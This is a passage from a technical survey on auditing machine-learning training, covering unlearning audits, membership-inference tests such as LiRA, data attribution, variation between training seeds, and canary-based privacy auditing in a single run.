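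The ranges in the last row come from different settings. Another certified method, *rewind-to-delete*, also had very low bounds. It returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains on the retain set from there and adds noise.

The curvature method has a certificate for convex losses. Its high bound for a neural network, whose loss is not convex, shows the danger of relying on a proof whose assumptions do not hold. Results for the other uncertified methods depended heavily on the data. One setting of the alternating method had a bound of about 100 for a random forget set and 0 for a forget set from different classes, so an auditor who tried only the second set would have found nothing wrong.

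According to the formula, the auditor would reach a bound of 80 by getting about 66% of its 3,000 guesses right. Each guess reveals a little, but getting that many right by luck would be practically impossible. So a bound this large (e^80 is about 10^35) does not mean that each photograph is fully exposed. This ε covers a forget set of 2,250 photographs, so it is not comparable with the competition's ε̂, which concerns a model's output on a single photograph.

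The calculation also assumes that δ is zero. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derive a formula for nonzero δ, but with thousands of groups, even a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ makes it useless. Certificates based on added noise usually allow a small δ, so a high bound from this auditor would be strong evidence of a problem but would not formally contradict such a certificate.

### Which randomness to hold fixed

An auditor has to decide which random choices may differ between the models in the comparison. In the competition's "Full" setup, all of them differ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues instead keep the starting weights and the data order the same in every run, which statisticians call *conditioning* on those choices. This narrows the reference distribution, so the comparison can reveal smaller traces of the forgotten data.

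Suppose that retrained models' scores for Anna's photograph have a standard deviation of 1 between seeds, and that unlearning leaves the score 0.2 too high for every seed. If the seeds vary, an auditor who uses a threshold halfway between the two averages can correctly sort only 54% of the models into unlearned and retrained, and ε̂ is 0.16. If the auditor instead fixes the starting weights and data order, and this reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, the auditor can sort 98% of the models correctly, and ε̂ rises to 3.76. The unlearning method would pass a test that allows ε = 1 in the first case and fail it in the second, although it leaves the score 0.2 too high in both.

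A method that meets the definition for every combination of starting weights and data order also meets it on average, because averaging both sides of the inequality preserves it. This holds only if the audit draws the starting weights and data order the same way for unlearned and reference models. For example, a developer who always retrains with seed 42 on deterministic software would produce identical models, and a test with two thresholds could easily distinguish them from models trained with many different seeds. The "Reuse-N-1" setup has a milder version of this mismatch.

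Fixing the starting weights and data order greatly narrows the reference distribution only if little else varies, as on deterministic software. Summers and Dinneen found that on ordinary software, GPU rounding alone can make models disagree about as much as all sources of randomness together. After long training, the distribution with fixed starting weights and data order may therefore be almost as wide as the full one.

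Whether to fix or vary the seed depends on the claim being audited. Someone who knows a developer's seed and can repeat the training could look for deleted data by comparing the model with one retrained from that seed, so a guarantee against such a person has to hold with the seed fixed. For a claim that a recipe with unlearning behaves like the same recipe with retraining, it makes more sense to vary the seed for both the unlearned and the retrained models.

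The two audits also use different references. The competition compares unlearned models with ordinary retrained ones, while Sarmasarkar and colleagues allow the reference procedure to add the same noise as the unlearning method. A certified method that adds noise could therefore fail the competition's test but pass theirs.

### When no test finds a difference

If an auditor cannot tell unlearned models from retrained ones, the unlearning may have worked, or the auditor may have used a weak test. The error rates of any one test give only a lower bound on ε, and a lower bound of zero does not rule out any value of ε.

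A test may also measure the wrong thing. The competition's tests use a single number, the model's confidence in the correct answer for a forgotten photograph, so they would miss an influence that appears only on other photographs of the same person. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues argue in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* that tests of a model's outputs often fail to detect information that remains in its intermediate layers. Someone with access to the weights might still recover that information.

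Some audits could not report a high ε even if the auditor guessed perfectly. With six groups, there are 20 ways to choose the three forgotten ones. If the auditor named all three correctly in each of 100 runs, it could be 95% confident that its chance of success was at least 97%, but the formula would give a lower bound on ε of only about 3.2. Sarmasarkar and colleagues give 4.00 for ten perfect runs, which appears to be the figure before halving. They found bounds near zero for the clipping method even with settings that guaranteed only ε = 100,000. The method may remove far more than its proof guarantees, but this audit could not have distinguished an ε of 5 from one of 100,000.

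To test how much of the gap comes from the auditor, Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited simple models with convex losses, where they could examine the weights directly. For a method that adds noise to a linear model, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.39 and 2.50 for guarantees of ε = 1 and ε = 10. For a curvature-based method with a guarantee of ε = 5, it gave a bound of only 0.29. These bounds were much closer to the guarantees than those for neural networks, but still well below them.

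An auditor can gauge a test's sensitivity by also running it on models that should fail. Tu and colleagues did this by including the unchanged original model in their comparison. If the test cannot detect the data to be forgotten in a model that never went through unlearning, its failure to detect them in an unlearned model is weak evidence that they were removed.

A low bound may also mean that the model learned too little to reveal anything. The proof for rewind-to-delete requires every step to process all the training data in a single batch, and the classifiers that Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained this way were only about 4% accurate before unlearning. When they raised the noise in the curvature method tenfold, the bound fell from 142.5 to 0.20, but test accuracy fell from 51% to 19%.

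## Can an audit tell what one training example did?

Auditors use membership inference to find out whether a model trained on a particular text or image, and data attribution to find out how the model would differ if it had not. In both cases, the effect of a single example is usually small compared with the variation between training runs, so an auditor can rarely say with confidence what the example did to one particular model, but can often estimate its average effect across models trained with the same recipe.

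### The likelihood-ratio test for membership

The best-known strong test is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. To test whether a target model trained on Anna's photograph, an auditor takes these steps:

1. Draw many random training sets from data like the target's, put the photograph in half of them, and train a reference model on each.
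2. Record the probability p that each model gives to the correct answer for the photograph. Convert it to a score, s = ln(p/(1 − p)), as in the unlearning competition.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the photograph and another to the scores of those trained without it.
4. Find the target model's score and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.
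5. Report the photograph as a training example if this ratio exceeds a threshold, chosen to keep false positives rare.

If N(s; μ, σ²) is the height at s of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ratio is

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²).

Suppose the scores average 4 with the photograph and 2 without it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A target model that gives the correct answer a probability of 98.2% has a score of 4, and the ratio is e², or about 7.4. A probability of 95.3% gives a score of 3 and a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

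LiRA therefore already uses a distribution of reference models. This distribution is wider than the range of models one recipe can produce, because the rest of the training data also differs between reference models.

Carlini and colleagues first tried a simpler test without reference models on a CIFAR-10 classifier, labeling an image a training example if the model's loss on it was low. This test was right 60% of the time overall, but of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were training examples. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified almost none of the training images, while LiRA with 256 reference models identified 8.4%.

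### From a ratio to a probability

A ratio of 7.4 multiplies the odds that the photograph is in the training data by 7.4, so the resulting probability depends on how likely that was before the test. The probability is 88% if half of all candidate photographs were in the training data, but 7% if only one in 100 was.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with common techniques against overfitting and used only the reference models to set LiRA's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.001%. When half of the candidates were training images, an average of 98% of positive results were correct. The average fell to 91% when one candidate in ten was a training image, and to 67% when one in 100 was.

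The false positive rate may also be wrong for a particular person. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single threshold for all examples controls only the average rate, so one person's photograph could have a much higher rate than another's. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the mean of each example's "without" scores from that example's score and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives every example about the same rate.

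Averages can also hide strong evidence about individual examples. Jälkö and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% detected 4% of training examples on average but detected some of them 99.9% of the time.

Another problem arises when auditors draw all their training sets from one limited pool of data. The sets overlap, so the reference models resemble each other more than they should, and the two curves look too narrow. If each set contains a share q of the pool, the observed variance is approximately

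σ²_observed = (1 − q)σ²_data + σ²_other,

where σ²_data is the variance that independently drawn training sets would cause and σ²_other comes from other sources, such as the random choices made in training.

In the example above, LiRA would rank a model trained with the photograph higher than one trained without it 92% of the time. With training sets that each contain half of the pool, the correct figure would be 84% if all the observed variance came from the data and 88% if half of it came from other sources. An auditor therefore needs to know how much of the variance comes from the data. Jälkö and colleagues estimate this by repeating the experiment with different values of q, which requires many more training runs.

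### Unstable results for language models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested LiRA on language models by training more than 4,000 reference models on web text. The models had between 10 million and one billion parameters. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

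In realistic conditions, with one pass through a dataset of the recommended size for the model, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend as the models grew. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. More passes over the same texts raised it much more, from 0.604 after one pass to 0.944 after three for a model with 140 million parameters and about 524,000 training texts.

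LiRA's results for single texts were unstable across models. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a different random half of about 16.8 million texts, so each text was in the training data of about 64 models. They used each model in turn as the target and the others as references. For each target trained on a given text, they calculated the probability that LiRA would correctly identify the text as a training example. This probability averaged 0.543 over all texts, and for a typical text it had a standard deviation of 0.143 between targets.

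Many results can therefore flip from one target model to the next. If a text had exactly these average values and its probabilities followed a bell curve, LiRA would favour the wrong answer for about 38% of the models trained on it. The seed does not explain all of this variation, because the target models also had different training data.

Jebreel and colleagues ran the same LiRA audit 12 times on one dataset, training 256 models each time. Each run used different seeds, which also determined which of the dataset's images each model trained on. On average, two audits agreed on about half of the images that either had flagged. All 12 agreed on only 7.6% of the images that at least one had flagged. The audits ranked images more consistently, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 between audits. LiRA may therefore be better at showing which kinds of examples are at risk than at proving that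 a particular example was in the training data.

Correctly identifying a text as a training example reveals little about what the model does with it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training examples for one of Hayes and colleagues' models, 713 were. The researchers then gave the model the beginning of each text and calculated how likely it was to reproduce the original continuation word for word. For the text among the 713 that was easiest to extract, someone would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting that continuation.

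### Separating influence from chance

In data attribution, the *influence* of a training example z on a measurement is the result for a model trained on all the data minus the result for a model trained without z. If training were deterministic, two runs would be enough to measure it.

With random training, the difference between two runs has two parts. In the notation used earlier, where F is the average result over all runs and e is the noise in one run, it is

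[F(D) − F(D ∖ z)] + [e(D, ξ) − e(D ∖ z, ξ′)].

The first bracket is the average effect of the example, and the second is chance. If the measurement has a standard deviation of σ between runs, comparing the average of n independent runs with the example to the average of n without it gives a standard error of σ√(2/n). Suppose a model's refusal rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs, and one document changes the average by 0.1 points. An auditor would need 3,200 runs with the document and 3,200 without it to make the effect twice as large as the standard error.

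Pairing the runs can reduce the number of runs needed. If each pair shares its random choices and the results within pairs have correlation ρ, the standard error becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.9, 320 pairs would be enough. *LoRIF* used this design for its 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed shared their starting weights, data order and batches, and the software was deterministic. As training amplifies the small change caused by the missing example, ρ falls towards zero and the benefit shrinks.

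Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining works but gives noisy results. A method that correctly predicts the average effect of removing an example may still match single retraining runs poorly.

Even one retraining run may be unaffordable for a large language model. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that approximate versions of this check still require hundreds of retraining runs, so they tested attribution methods on practical tasks instead. In one task, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The methods did much worse when the ordinary data included refusals of toxic requests, which look similar to unsafe examples. No method was best at every task, and simple alternatives sometimes did as well or better.

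### Influence on a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose *distributional* data attribution, which compares all the models that training might produce with and without an example. Let X be a measurement on a random model trained with the example, and Y the same measurement on a random model trained without it. They give three ways to measure influence:

- **Mean influence** is E[X] − E[Y], the change in the average result.
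- **Variance influence** is Var(Y) − Var(X), the increase in variation between runs when the example is removed.
- **Wasserstein influence** measures how far results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two equally large samples of a single number, it is found by sorting both, pairing them in order, and taking the square root of the average squared difference.

The next table gives invented results for four runs on each dataset.

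| Training data | Results of four runs | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 4, 4, 6, 6 | – | – | – |
| Without Anna's photograph | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 0 | +8 | 2 |
| Without Ben's photograph | 3, 3, 5, 5 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

Ben's photograph has more influence on the mean. Removing Anna's leaves the mean unchanged but makes individual models much less predictable, so hers has more influence on the distribution.

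Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in a small regression problem, where networks learned a curve from points with one input each. They compared the networks' predictions at one test input after removing different points, and found that the most influential point depended on the measure. Removing point 30 shifted the average prediction the most. Removing point 31 shifted it only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain, which gave point 31 the largest Wasserstein influence.

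For a safety audit, the variation may matter more than the average. A document could make a few runs much less safe without changing a recipe's average refusal rate, and an auditor who measured only the mean influence would miss this. *f-INE* also compares distributions, but it defines influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish them. Its scores were more consistent across seeds than those of earlier methods.

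### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from the finished model alone. If θ is the model's weights, N the number of training examples, H the curvature of the average loss and g the gradient of the loss on example z, then

θ(without z) ≈ θ + (1/N)H⁻¹g.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss on an example with value y is ½(w − y)². Training on the values 1, 2 and 6 gives their average, w = 3. For the value 6, g is −3 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it lowers w to 2. The true value is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. With N examples, the formula predicts (N − 1)/N of the true change in this model, so the error becomes negligible for large datasets.

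*Unrolled differentiation* follows the training run instead. At each step, it keeps a running estimate, r, of how far the weights would have moved if the example had been missing:

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + (η/B)gₜ.

Here η is the step size, B is the batch size, Hₜ is the curvature of the batch's average loss, and gₜ is the example's gradient if the example is in the batch and zero otherwise. The first term is the earlier formula for how a small difference between two runs grows or shrinks. The second adds the effect of the missing example. Adding the final r to the trained weights gives an estimate of the retrained model's weights.

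In the one-weight model, suppose training starts at w = 0 and uses one example at a time, with a step size of 0.5. If Anna's example (y = 6) comes before Ben's (y = 2), w goes to 3 and then to 2.5. Anna's example makes r = −3, and the next step halves this to −1.5. The estimate without her example is therefore 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, exactly the result of training on Ben's example alone. If Ben's example comes first, w ends at 3.5 and r is −2.5.

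The same example therefore has an influence of 1.5 in one order and 2.5 in the other. Even a perfect measurement of its influence on one model thus depends on the random data order. Hayes and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models, where texts from later in training tended to be easier to detect.

To estimate distributional influence, an auditor trains several models with different seeds, adds each model's own r to its weights, and compares the results before and after. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts concrete strength, using a fixed part of the training data as the part to remove. The estimated distributions were closer than the original ones, in both average and Wasserstein distance, to the distributions from models actually retrained without that data.

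They also proved that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function formula after long training, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof treats each run separately, so it does not require the loss to have a single lowest point. In the concrete experiment, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90%. On MNIST, influence functions correctly identified digits whose removal would reduce the variation between runs.

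These are small networks, but unrolling has also worked on a larger one. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a data attribution library, reports that Ilyas and Engstrom's unrolling method, MAGIC, scored a correlation of 0.98 on the language model GPT-2 after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. But unrolling needs checkpoints from during training. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen have published only the final weights, so outsiders can use unrolling on these models only for fine-tuning they do themselves.

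Attribution methods can also add noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* notes that scores can depend on which trained model a method analyses and on random approximations in its calculations. Researchers therefore often average scores over several repetitions.

All these methods extrapolate from a very small change in an example's weight. If removing an example early would lead training to a different low-loss region, a small correction to the original model's parameters may not predict the result.

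### Models that generate their own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own answers, so its early training affects the data it sees later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that removing an example can then mean two things. Suppose a model is updated on its first answer and then gives a second. To ask what would have happened without that update, an auditor can keep the second answer as recorded, which Rege calls replay, or let the model without that update produce a new one.

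Rege constructs a case in which a training example has a positive effect when recorded data is replayed and a negative effect when the model generates new data. Rege also proves that replay cannot, in general, reveal the effect with new data. An exception is a setting where the model affects later data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the original model sometimes made the choices that the changed model would make.

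Many language models go through reinforcement learning after pre-training. An auditor who wants to know the full effect of an early example on such a model may have to let the model generate its later training data again.

### Did this text cause that behaviour?

A court might ask whether a model would have given dangerous advice if a particular document had not been in its training data. Proof that the document was in the data does not answer that question. If the developer's records are complete and reliable, they are usually better evidence than LiRA of whether the document was there.

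Repeated training can sometimes support an answer. Suppose an auditor trains a model from each of 100 seeds, once with the document and once without it, and the dangerous advice appears in 60 runs with it and 20 without it. At most 20 of the 60 seeds that produced the advice with the document also produced it without, so for at least 40 of them, or two thirds, the advice depended on the document. If the deployed model is a typical run of this recipe, the document more likely than not caused its behaviour.

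A smaller effect leaves the question open. If the advice appears in 22 runs with the document and 20 without, the document may have made the difference in anywhere from 2 to all 22 of the runs with it. The auditor could still estimate that the document raises the risk by about two percentage points, but 100 seeds would be too few to establish even that.

If the developer kept the seed and used deterministic software, the auditor could repeat the deployed model's training without the example, or estimate the result with Ilyas and Engstrom's method. An average over many seeds would not show the example's effect on that particular run.

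The result of retraining once without a document is easy to misread, because removing any document disturbs training. If the dangerous advice disappears, the auditor can check by retraining again, each time removing a different unrelated document of similar length instead. If the advice often disappears in those runs too, there is little reason to blame the original document.

The result also depends on what the auditor removes. If the training data contain two copies of a document and either is enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes that copy appear harmless. The auditor should therefore remove all copies and close paraphrases together. The finding would then apply to the whole group, which matters if the copies came from different people.

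## What can an auditor learn from a few training runs, or only one?

The audits described so far can take hundreds or thousands of training runs. Most auditors can do only a few, and for a large language model the developer's own run may be the only one. A few runs can reveal large effects and give a rough average, but they cannot rule out rare failures. One run is enough for claims about the finished model. If the auditor planted suitable examples before training, that run can also give a lower limit on how much the training procedure reveals about its data. A single run does not directly measure how much another run would differ.

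### Original models and unlearning runs

Chance enters an unlearning audit twice, when the developer trains the original model and when the unlearning method runs. Lanyon and colleagues work out how each contributes to the error of an average score. Suppose an auditor trains I original models with different seeds and runs the unlearning method J times on each. The score from unlearning run j on original model i is

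Z_ij = μ + a_i + b_ij,

where μ is the average over all possible runs, a_i is the effect of the original model, and b_ij is the effect of chance during unlearning. The variances of a_i and b_ij are σ²_train and σ²_unlearn. All J unlearning runs from one original share the same a_i, so averaging them shrinks only the second variance, to σ²_unlearn/J. Averaging over I independent originals then divides the total by I:

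Var(average) = (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J) / I.

The variance cannot fall below σ²_train/I, however large J is. Yet researchers commonly evaluate unlearning methods with one original model and three to ten unlearning runs.

Lanyon and colleagues measured the two variances by running each unlearning method ten times on each of 75 image classifiers. In most of the experiments, the methods had to remove an entire class of images. One method, UNSIR, first trains the model on noise that damages its knowledge of the class, then repairs the rest of its knowledge with retained images. With UNSIR, the variance in accuracy on test images of the forgotten class was 38.6 between original models and 22.9 between unlearning runs. These are averages over ten combinations of dataset and class, which differed widely. Putting these averages into the formula gives the following standard errors.

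| Original models (I) | Unlearning runs on each (J) | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 |

Ten unlearning runs from one original are therefore much less informative than one unlearning run from each of ten originals.

Repeating an unlearning method on one original model is most misleading when the method itself is deterministic. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. The published code averaged gradients within each batch before squaring them, so its results depended on how the program shuffled the images. Lanyon and colleagues corrected the order of these operations, which made the method deterministic. Repeating it on one original then gave the same score every time, which a researcher might mistake for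 a very precise result. But the average variance between originals was 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points.

Other methods need fewer original models. When a method that assigns random labels was used to make a model forget one subclass within a larger class, most of the variance in its scores came from unlearning (43.4, compared with 7.2 from training). When it was used to make a model forget a whole class, its scores hardly varied.

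For a fixed budget, the best number of unlearning runs per original is

J = √(σ²_unlearn c_train / (σ²_train c_unlearn)),

rounded up, where c_train is the cost of training an original and c_unlearn is the cost of unlearning and testing. Suppose training costs ten times as much as unlearning and testing. For UNSIR, the formula gives J = 3. With a budget equal to 110 unlearning runs, eight originals with three runs each give a standard error of 2.4 points, hardly better than ten originals with one run each. One original with 100 unlearning runs gives 6.2. High precision is expensive under any plan. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that a 95% confidence interval two points wide would take an average of 184 originals for UNSIR.

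An auditor also has to decide how many retrained models to use. If R retrained models have scores with a variance of σ²_retrain, the squared standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE² = (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)/I + σ²_retrain/R.

The second term is often small, because retrained models' average scores usually vary less than unlearned models' do. If retrained models had a standard deviation of one point, comparing one UNSIR model with one retrained model would give a standard error of 7.9 points. Adding nine retrained models would barely change this, but adding nine original models, each unlearned once, would reduce it to 2.7 points. This applies only to average scores, so an auditor who wants to know how often retrained models get Anna's photograph right still needs many retrained models.

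Lanyon and colleagues also fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on facts about invented authors, using five seeds, and then made it unlearn some of those facts. For some unlearning methods, the five forgetting scores covered almost the whole possible range. Each score was a p-value from a statistical comparison with a model that had never seen the forget set. Such p-values vary widely even when the two distributions are identical, so part of the spread may come from the measure. Each fine-tuning run took only about ten minutes, so this stage is quick to repeat, but all five runs started from the same pre-trained model.

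### What a few runs can rule out

For safety, the worst runs may matter more than the average. If n runs of a recipe all pass a test, the recipe's failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. For a numerical score, the chance that one more run will fall outside the range of the first n is 2/(n + 1), because the new run is as likely as any other to be the highest or the lowest. Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and were not selected for their results.

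| Runs | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures | Chance that the next score falls outside the range so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 3 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 59 | 5% | 3% |

The same reasoning applies when an auditor compares one unlearned model with n retrained models. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, the unlearned model would have a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest. With fewer than 19 retrained models, no result can reach the usual 5% significance level unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve reduces the number needed, but some recipes produce scores that don't follow one, as the failed runs of Choi and colleagues show.

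Small numbers of runs work better for comparing recipes with very different results. If an auditor trained three models with each of two equivalent recipes, the first recipe's models would have a 1 in 20 chance of taking the top three places. With four models each, the chance of taking the top four would be 1 in 70.

### What repeated pre-training costs

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models with seven billion parameters each, changing only the starting weights. Each run used 256 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 GPU-hours, so all ten took about 153,000 GPU-hours.

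Running 13 benchmarks on one model took about 28 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the compute used to train it. An auditor who can train only a few models should therefore test each one thoroughly. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 percentage points with all 10,042 questions and about ten times as large with a selection of 100.

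In these experiments, variation between seeds was usually smaller than the margin of error from using a limited number of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.1 points and the 95% margin of error was 4.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the opposite when they fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, with training variation about twice as large as the usual sampling error. The two studies repeated different stages of training and used different models and tests, so an auditor cannot assume that either result holds for a new training recipe.

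Madaan and colleagues also kept the data order fixed, so their figures may understate the variation between runs. They found that scores varied less relative to their average, on every benchmark they compared, when they used the probability a model gives to an answer instead of marking the answer right or wrong. This can help when an auditor has only a few runs, provided the probabilities reflect the behaviour the auditor cares about.

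### Public families of models

Some researchers have already run pre-training repeatedly and published the results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the existing Pythia language models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) released the models that Chang and colleagues later used for their jailbreak tests.

| Family | Datasets | Model sizes (parameters) | Complete runs | Public? |
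|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 1 | 14 million to 410 million | 10 at each of five sizes | Yes |
| DataDecide | 25 | 4 million to 1 billion | 3 per dataset at 1 billion | Yes |
| Madaan and colleagues' models | 1 | 7 billion | 10 | No |

DataDecide also has second and third runs for its smaller models, but these stop after a quarter of the planned computation. PolyPythias has 154 checkpoints for each run, so an auditor can see when two runs begin to differ.

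These families let an auditor measure a reference distribution without pre-training any models. In a few cases, DataDecide also contains the counterfactual. It has models trained on a dataset called Dolma 1.7 and on versions of it without code or without Reddit posts, so an auditor could study how Reddit posts affect a behaviour by comparing three complete runs that included them with three that didn't. For most questions about particular documents, no such version of the dataset exists.

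The families also show that a single run could be misleading. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models trained with different seeds, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical answers. Agreement on multiple-choice questions settled at about 0.5. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden loss spikes during training. An auditor with only one of those ten models would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier.

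If only one run of a new recipe exists, an auditor could estimate the variation from a similar public family of models. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations in accuracy of up to 2 percentage points between their largest models for some datasets. But variation in accuracy is a poor guide to variation in other behaviour, so the auditor should measure the behaviour under audit in the public models, after giving them post-training as close as possible to that of the audited model. Even then, an estimate from models with at most one billion parameters may not hold for a much larger one.

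### Repeating only part of the process

The "three seeds" behind a reported result may be seeds for training, fine-tuning or testing. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, tested one finished model three times with different seeds. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points on every task measured. The model always output its most probable next word, so little could change between tests. The researchers warn that this spread does not measure the uncertainty from their choice of test items. It also does not show how another trained model would score.

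Repeating only the post-training is more informative but misses differences that arise earlier. In the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, an auditor who varied only the post-training seed would have seen the correlation of 0.984 but not the drop to 0.811 between pre-training runs.

Averaging over fine-tuning runs does not remove the differences between pre-training runs. *Mini-Model Adaptation* (2022) compared four pre-training runs of an Arabic language model, averaging the scores of each over five fine-tuning runs. The averages differed by up to 3.1 points on a question-answering test. The pre-training run that did best on a test of logical inference did worst on question answering, so an auditor could not use either test to identify a generally better run.

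Another shortcut is to repeat only the end of pre-training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports one full run per experiment because of limited resources. To estimate the variation, the researchers took one model after 90% of its training and completed the last 10% three times with different data. The average over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, although scores on one benchmark differed by 1.7. The three models shared the early stage of training, when Kwok and colleagues found that small changes have the largest effects. The result therefore supports claims about the last part of training but probably underestimates the variation between whole runs.

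### Smaller models as stand-ins

An auditor might instead train many small models on the same data. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at one billion parameters for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small model took roughly 2% of the computation of a large one, because it was smaller and trained on proportionally less text.

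Small models predicted results well on some science questions, but on other tests the ranking was unreliable until the models were almost as large as the target.

All of this concerns average performance on ordinary benchmarks. An auditor who needs the spread between runs, or the frequency of a rare failure, has less reason to trust small models. In the grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, for example, nobody could have predicted from the smaller models' scores that the larger ones would split into two groups. An auditor can still use small models to find behaviour that varies between seeds, then check that behaviour on a few large models.

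### Variants of one trained model

An auditor can also generate variants of a finished model by leaving dropout on at a low rate after training. Each random dropout pattern gives a slightly different model, and variants with almost the same accuracy as the original belong to the Rashomon set. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) introduced this method as an alternative to repeated retraining. It also gives conditions under which a variant very probably belongs to the set, with a proof that applies as the number of weights approaches infinity.

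The method takes little enough compute to produce thousands of models. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) drew 5,000 variants from a single trained model at each of ten dropout rates, from 1% to 10%.

However, these dropout variants share the same starting weights, data order and training history. An auditor can use them to show that other models of similar accuracy exist close to the trained one, and to find people whose predictions change easily. The auditor can't use them to tell how often retraining would produce each kind of model, because the dropout rate determines how much the variants differ. Unrolled differentiation comes closer to answering that question because it estimates the effect of removing data, but it needs checkpoints from the training run.

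### Small sets of models for decisions about people

A few models may be enough to reveal a serious conflict over a decision about one person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers of high-risk AI systems train several models of similar accuracy and measure how much they disagree about each person. The individual conflict ratio measures this disagreement, and δ-ambiguity measures conflict across a whole dataset. The organisation using the system would receive this information and could send disputed cases to a human.

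Frohnapfel and colleagues base their legal argument mainly on Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which require providers to document accuracy for specific persons or groups as well as overall. They argue that if equally accurate models disagree about a person, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person, and they therefore count disagreement as a measure of individual performance.

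The law does not mention predictive multiplicity, and Article 13 requires information about specific persons or groups only "when appropriate". A regulator could read this as a request for accuracy figures by age or sex. The proposal also measures whether models agree rather than whether they are correct.

The method is practical because it needs only retraining, which works with any kind of model. Providers can vary the starting weights, the settings or the training data. The evidence comes from tabular data, where retraining usually takes little compute, so it does not show that a few runs are enough for a large language model. A small set of models can also miss conflicting decisions. If ten models all approve a loan, the applicant can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of comparable runs would refuse it. But three approvals and seven refusals would be clear evidence that the decision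 depends on the choice of model.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, studied how well a small set of models can stand in for a whole Rashomon set when an organisation decides which cases a human should review. They averaged the models' predictions and flagged a case if the average was close to the threshold or if the predictions changed when they slightly altered the input. Modestly sized sets flagged nearly the same cases as the full Rashomon set. They also left far fewer wrong predictions unreviewed than a single model did, though they sent moderately more cases to review.

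These experiments included large language models fine-tuned to classify tabular data, so the approach is not limited to traditional tabular models. But repeating the fine-tuning does not capture differences between pre-training runs.

### Planted examples in a single run

Steinke and colleagues found a way to get many observations from one training run. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), they test a claim of differential privacy, which limits how much one example can change the distribution of trained models. The procedure is as follows:

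1. Prepare m examples, called *canaries*, that would be easy to recognise if the model learned them.
2. Toss a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, and train one model.
3. Give each canary a score that tends to be higher if the model trained on it, such as the negative of the loss.
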